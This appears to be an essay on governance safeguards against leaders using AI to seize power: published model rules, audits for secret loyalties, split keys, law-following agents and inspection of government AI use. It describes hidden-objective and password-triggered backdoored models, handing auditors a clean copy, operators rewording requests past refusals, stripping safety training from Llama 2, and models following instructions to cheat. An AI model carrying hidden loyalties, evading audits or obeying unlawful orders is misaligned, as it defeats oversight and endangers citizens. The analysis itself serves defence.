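A right to correct a false profile helps only after an agency has made one, and only while courts can still make the agency obey. Governance researchers want some limits to take effect earlier, inside the AI system or the organisation that builds it. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures against each of the three risk factors they identify: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. A determined leader could undo most of these measures, so it matters how long that would take and how many people would notice.

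### Published rules on legitimate use

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to publish rules against helping anyone stage a coup, and to write the same limits into government contracts. They also want governments to adopt their own rules, including a ban on official AI systems serving partisan interests. A president who wanted an AI workforce openly loyal to him or her would then have to break a published rule or ask someone to change it.

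Published rules let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its maker promised. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions, and then published them. Users noticed the change quickly because the answers were strange. They would probably have taken much longer to notice if Grok had given one political party slightly worse legal advice.

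A company can rewrite its rules whenever it likes, or leave the published rules in place and privately run a model that doesn't follow them. A law requiring public notice before any change would slow down the rewriting, but only inspection can reveal the private model.

### Audits for secret loyalties

Auditors can check a model for secret loyalties only if the AI company gives them access, though a government can make an audit a condition of buying the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its training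 data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), did not.

Talking to a model is a weak test if a password activates the loyalty. Suppose the password is five words in a fixed order, each from a list of 10,000. The number of possible passwords is

10,000⁵ = 10²⁰

An auditor who tried a billion possible passwords a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Auditors therefore need the training records and tools for examining the model's internal workings. A loyalty that had to guide an army through a complicated coup might be easier to find than a password, because it would have to affect the model's behaviour in many situations.

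A chief executive could also give the auditors a clean copy of the model and deliver a different one to the army. Auditors can guard against this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the model they tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The army would refuse any model with a different fingerprint. This works only if the officer who compares the codes does not answer to the plotter.

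### Security that binds executives

AI companies protect their models from thieves, but Davidson and colleagues want them to protect the models from their own senior executives too. They argue that no one person should be able to alter a training run or use a version of the model that lacks safeguards. Two people would have to approve each sensitive action, and the company would keep records that neither could delete. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to model weights, but it did not require the new standard to stop sophisticated insiders.

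An executive can get around such controls by replacing the people who run them. The board of OpenAI had clear legal authority over Sam Altman when it dismissed him in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The episode shows that formal power over an executive may have little effect in practice. It also shows how much power the staff had, most of which they would lose if AI did their work.

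### Shared access, several suppliers and limits on command

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share their most capable systems with several independent institutions so that none has exclusive access. They also recommend that the legislature, as well as the executive, hire people who understand these systems. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. With a model as good as the president's, a congressional committee could check his lawyers' arguments and search his agencies' records for signs of abuse. The president could still classify the best model or press its maker to delay everyone else's access, so a law would have to give each branch access on the same date.

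They also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, which would prevent one company's hidden loyalty from controlling every weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering secretly loyal systems. An army with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing control of everything. If it buys a third of its systems from each of three suppliers, the chance that all three are disloyal is

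0.05³ ≈ 1 in 8,000

but the chance that at least one is disloyal is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Davidson has suggested that a tenth of a military's AI systems could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. Using three suppliers could therefore make a coup more likely, unless the loyal systems would resist the disloyal ones. Three suppliers also offer less protection if they all build on the same underlying model. A government can remove that protection by excluding suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic for other reasons.

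A further rule would stop any one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup. If nobody could directly control more than 1% of them, a plotter who needed 10% would have to win over ten commanders. If each had a 90% chance of complying, as in the earlier toy model, all ten would agree about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A president could improve those odds by promoting loyalists first. He could also order the software's administrators to lift the limit, perhaps by citing a war in which it had slowed the army down. Changing the limit should therefore require the legislature's consent.

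### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Dividing command keeps more people in a position to refuse, but AI systems can also be built to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require this of AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings. These agents, defined as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert, would serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

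In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election sends a secret order, through an AI adviser, to a team of military hacking agents. The agents learn that her opponent will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus. They take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, and they imitate foreign hackers to hide who did it. A soldier given the same order would have had a duty to disobey, because it was an order to commit murder.

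The president in this scenario might not expect punishment. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. Lawyers dispute whether that covers such an order, but a president who believed it did might take the risk. Other immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want refusal to supplement punishment, because refusal can stop the crime before anyone dies.

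Earlier scholars doubted that machines could follow the law, because they assumed programmers would have to translate each statute into code. Language models can read statutes as written. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time. It recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time, though an agent can look up a statute. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult human lawyers in hard cases.

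An AI system that can state the law accurately may still follow instructions to break it. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that language models were more likely than people to carry out instructions to cheat, for example by misreporting dice rolls for money. The most effective safeguard they tested was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own instructions, which a dishonest user would leave out. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

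The proposal would also place legal duties on the agents themselves. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation, since an agent would have duties without a person's full legal rights. Such a duty would protect nobody if the agent behaved well in tests and then helped with a crime. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want proof that agents obey the law even when told not to, before a government entrusts them with its powers. The idea is still at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than forty scholars and does not claim they reached a consensus.

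A government that holds a model's weights can retrain it to obey. A law could forbid agencies to use a model retrained this way, but someone would have to check which model they were running.

### An order that is lawful on paper

Few leaders would put an order for murder in writing. Suppose instead that a president's aides tell a tax agency's AI agents to audit 200 charities that filed their accounts late. Of these, 180 have criticised the president, although his critics make up only 30% of all the charities that filed late. A fair selection would include about 60 critics, and hardly ever more than 80.

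American law already recognises this kind of abuse. In the 1880s San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 others. The Supreme Court ruled in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) that enforcing a neutral law in this way was unconstitutional. Since 1998 a statute has also barred the president and his staff from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

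An agent that saw the whole list might notice the pattern. But if the aides gave each charity to a separate copy, each copy would see only one late filing and a lawful reason for an audit, so relying on individual agents to refuse is a poor defence. The agency would need a record of who drew up the list and why, and an inspector who could examine all the cases together.

Somebody must also decide what the law means. An executive order of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive-branch employees. If the same rule applied to AI agents, an agent that followed the law would follow the president's reading of it. Letting the model decide would give the company that trained it great influence. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they can't rule on the thousands of instructions an agency gives its AI agents every day.

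One compromise is for agents to refuse clear crimes, carry out ordinary orders and hold doubtful ones until an independent lawyer or a judge has looked at them. Let *p* be the chance that an order is unlawful, *H* the harm from carrying out an unlawful order and *D* the harm from delaying a lawful one. Holding the order is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If arresting opponents unlawfully does 100 times as much harm as a day's delay, the agent should delay an arrest order whenever *p* is above about 1%. In air defence, a delay may do as much harm as an unlawful shot, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but a legislature could set different thresholds for arrests, audits and weapons before any dispute arises.

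Refusals also have to become known, as they did in Watergate. When a model refuses an order, the person who gave it may be the only one who knows, and he can reword it and try again. An automatic report to an outside inspector would make a model's refusal more like an official's resignation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help with such power grabs, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution absolutely forbids helping any group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. For lesser cases, it tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining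 power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. It also warns that existing laws may fail to prevent abuses of power, which matters when a leader has changed the law first.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, is less specific about seizures of power. It rules out helping with persecution or mass surveillance, and says OpenAI will not allow people to use its models to erode participation in civic life. Users and the businesses that build on the models cannot override these limits. The Model Spec also tells models not to act as law enforcers or whistleblowers, so a model that refused an unlawful order would not report it on its own initiative.

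Public tests of the rules on power are scarce. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and profit. The models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Where OpenAI's models disagreed with one another, they broke OpenAI's rules far more often. This suggests that vague or conflicting rules produce unreliable behaviour, though most of the requests did not concern political power.

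In real use, according to Anthropic's threat report, Claude refused openly repressive requests from Chinese and Iranian operators but often helped when they reworded them. These refusals might stop an impulsive official, but a security service can keep rewording its requests.

The rules may not cover the models that matter most. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. In June 2025 the company announced models for American national-security agencies. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material, which is reasonable for analysts who work with such material, but the public can't see which other refusals have changed.

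Refusals written by companies also give power to companies. A firm that can train its model not to help with a coup could train it not to help with an antitrust case against the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with a chosen set of values. That would leave companies less to decide, and voters can replace the legislators who make the law. But each company would still train its own model to follow the law, so it could favour itself in doubtful cases. The objection to company power is strongest when a firm has no serious competitor, and weaker when the firm publishes a short list of refusals and a government can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did.

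### Safeguards for a national project

If the government combined all frontier AI development in one project, there would be no other developer to buy from. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any such project "coup-proof" from the start. Their other remedies would apply inside the project: published rules for its models, audits for secret loyalties, security measures that bind its leaders, and access for institutions outside the executive.

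Because the project would have no competitors to expose its mistakes, several institutions would need to approve its main decisions, such as starting a large training run or removing a model's safeguards. Cryptography can enforce this. Engineers can lock the model with a key and divide the key among five people, so that any three can unlock it together but two cannot. Suppose a plotter has a 20% chance of winning over each keyholder, independently of the others. The chance that he wins over at least three is

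10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 6%

against 20% if one person held the whole key. If the president appointed all five, their choices would hardly be independent, and most of this protection would disappear. Congress, the courts and the executive should therefore each choose some of the keyholders.

Congress tried something similar after the Manhattan Project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear research under a civilian commission and required it to keep a new joint congressional committee "fully and currently informed". This meant that at least some legislators would know the purpose of any nuclear weapons programme Congress funded. The committee later promoted nuclear power enthusiastically, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Overseers who deal with one project every day can come to share its aims, so a legislature would do well to rotate the committee's members and pay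 for a separate team of critics.

A president could still bypass these controls by declaring an emergency or starting a second, secret project. A second project would at least be hard to hide if it needed a huge data centre, so the legislature should have the right to know who is using the country's largest clusters.

### Between an overbearing state and a weak one

A government bound by all these controls might be too slow to protect anyone. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) look for a balance, using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society, and an "absent Leviathan", one too weak to keep order or protect rights. A country stays free only while state and society can each restrain the other, and AI could upset that balance in either direction.

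Bullock and colleagues illustrate the first danger with self-driving cars. Drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police usually ignore it. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 American regulators had the company recall the update. When machines make every small violation visible, a law that people tolerated because officials rarely enforced it can become oppressive. They suggest that constant enforcement may also push legislators to repair bad laws. That is optimistic, because a leader who benefits from a law that makes everyone guilty of something has no reason to repair it.

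The second danger arises if AI spreads faster among private groups than within government. Criminals could use it to create false identities and financial structures that no tax inspector could follow, and insurgents could use it to organise. Bullock's short summary of the argument, *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* (Americans for Responsible Innovation), says that a government will lose to bad actors if it adopts AI too slowly, but risks enabling surveillance if it adopts AI too fast and with too few safeguards.

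A more capable state can also be fairer. The American tax service has had a high audit rate for poor people who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its crude software to check. Bullock and colleagues expect better AI to take more account of people's circumstances and to handle the complicated returns of the rich.

Three kinds of safeguard are recommended. Engineers would build privacy technology to limit what the state can see, including systems that analyse encrypted data without revealing it. Agencies would keep humans in a position to approve or reject what AI officials propose, and legislatures would set up democratic oversight of those officials, so that someone stays responsible for what the state does. Governments would try new arrangements on a small scale first.

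A leader could abuse the first through the "authorized privacy piercing" that the paper would allow in defined circumstances, if he got to define them. He could defeat the second by giving each reviewer thousands of decisions a day. The paper's main weakness is that it says little about who should hold these powers. But it identifies centralised control as perhaps the most important danger, so its recommendations fit well with the divided keys and shared access described above.

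### Spreading defensive technology

Giving everyone better defences is another way to restrain an overbearing state without weakening the police. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples include encryption, secure software and protection against disease. No central authority has to run such defences, so a leader can't disable them by dismissing a few officials.

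A defence such as encryption protects people better when it is widely used. The surveillance platform in Mali flags people who use encryption. Out of 25 million SIM cards, it would flag 250,000 if 1% of users encrypted their messages and 22.5 million if 90% did. At 90%, the flag would be almost useless for finding dissidents. People with nothing to hide therefore protect those who do by encrypting their own messages, and the people they protect include some criminals.

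AI could also provide other defences, such as finding and repairing flaws in the software that newspapers and opposition parties use, or helping someone appeal when an agency refuses a permit. These defences would not stop police who came to someone's door. A model that can repair software may also be able to attack it, and Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may require limits on some powerful capabilities.

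Open models complicate every check that depends on a refusal. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A government can do the same to any model it can download. The platform in Mali kept running after Anthropic's ban because it used a locally installed model. Built-in refusals restrain a state only while it needs something from a supplier that it cannot get elsewhere. Limits on data purchases, military command and the government's own conduct apply whichever model an agency uses. Open models also help auditors and opposition groups, who might otherwise depend on the goodwill of the companies they want to examine.

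### Who inspects the government?

The people these checks are meant to restrain may be able to remove them, as President Trump showed when he removed inspectors general and members of the privacy board. No technical design can prevent this, because a leader who controls the building can eventually replace the machines and the engineers.

But a check can be useful even if it does not last. If Singh is right that officers in a coup watch one another to see who will win, a public breach of the check gives them a reason to refuse orders before the leader has a loyal machine force. Officers get no such warning if the leader can switch the check off in secret. Legislatures also have to create these checks early, while they can still make the executive accept them.

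Outside inspectors are the obvious way to make a breach public. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. Such an evaluator could examine a model during the months when only staff can use it, and might notice an executive running a private version. Six companies also agreed to an external auditor under the White House Accord. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so.

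These measures mostly inspect firms:

| Measure | Inspects AI firms? | Inspects governments' use of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | No |
| External auditors under the White House Accord | Yes, but no court can enforce it | No |
| Model evaluations under the EU's AI Act | Yes, by law | Not where the use is purely for national security |
| US inspectors general | Mainly as government contractors | Yes, but the president can dismiss them |
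| Government Accountability Office | Mainly as government contractors | Yes, but with limited access to intelligence systems |

Company audits can still protect citizens indirectly, by finding a secret loyalty before an army buys the model. They cannot show what an intelligence agency does with the model afterwards, or whether the agency has removed the model's refusals. Mandatory audits could strengthen the executive if it chose the auditors and received their reports, because it would learn about every company's systems while keeping its own hidden.

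A legislature could close much of this gap by extending the same audit to agencies that buy frontier models. Evaluators with security clearances would check that the agency was running the version they had tested, read its records of refused orders and look for patterns such as the 180 charities. They would report to the legislature and to a court, and the president could not dismiss them. Agencies would object that more people would know their secrets. That is a real drawback, but they already accept it when they let a private company's engineers install the model.
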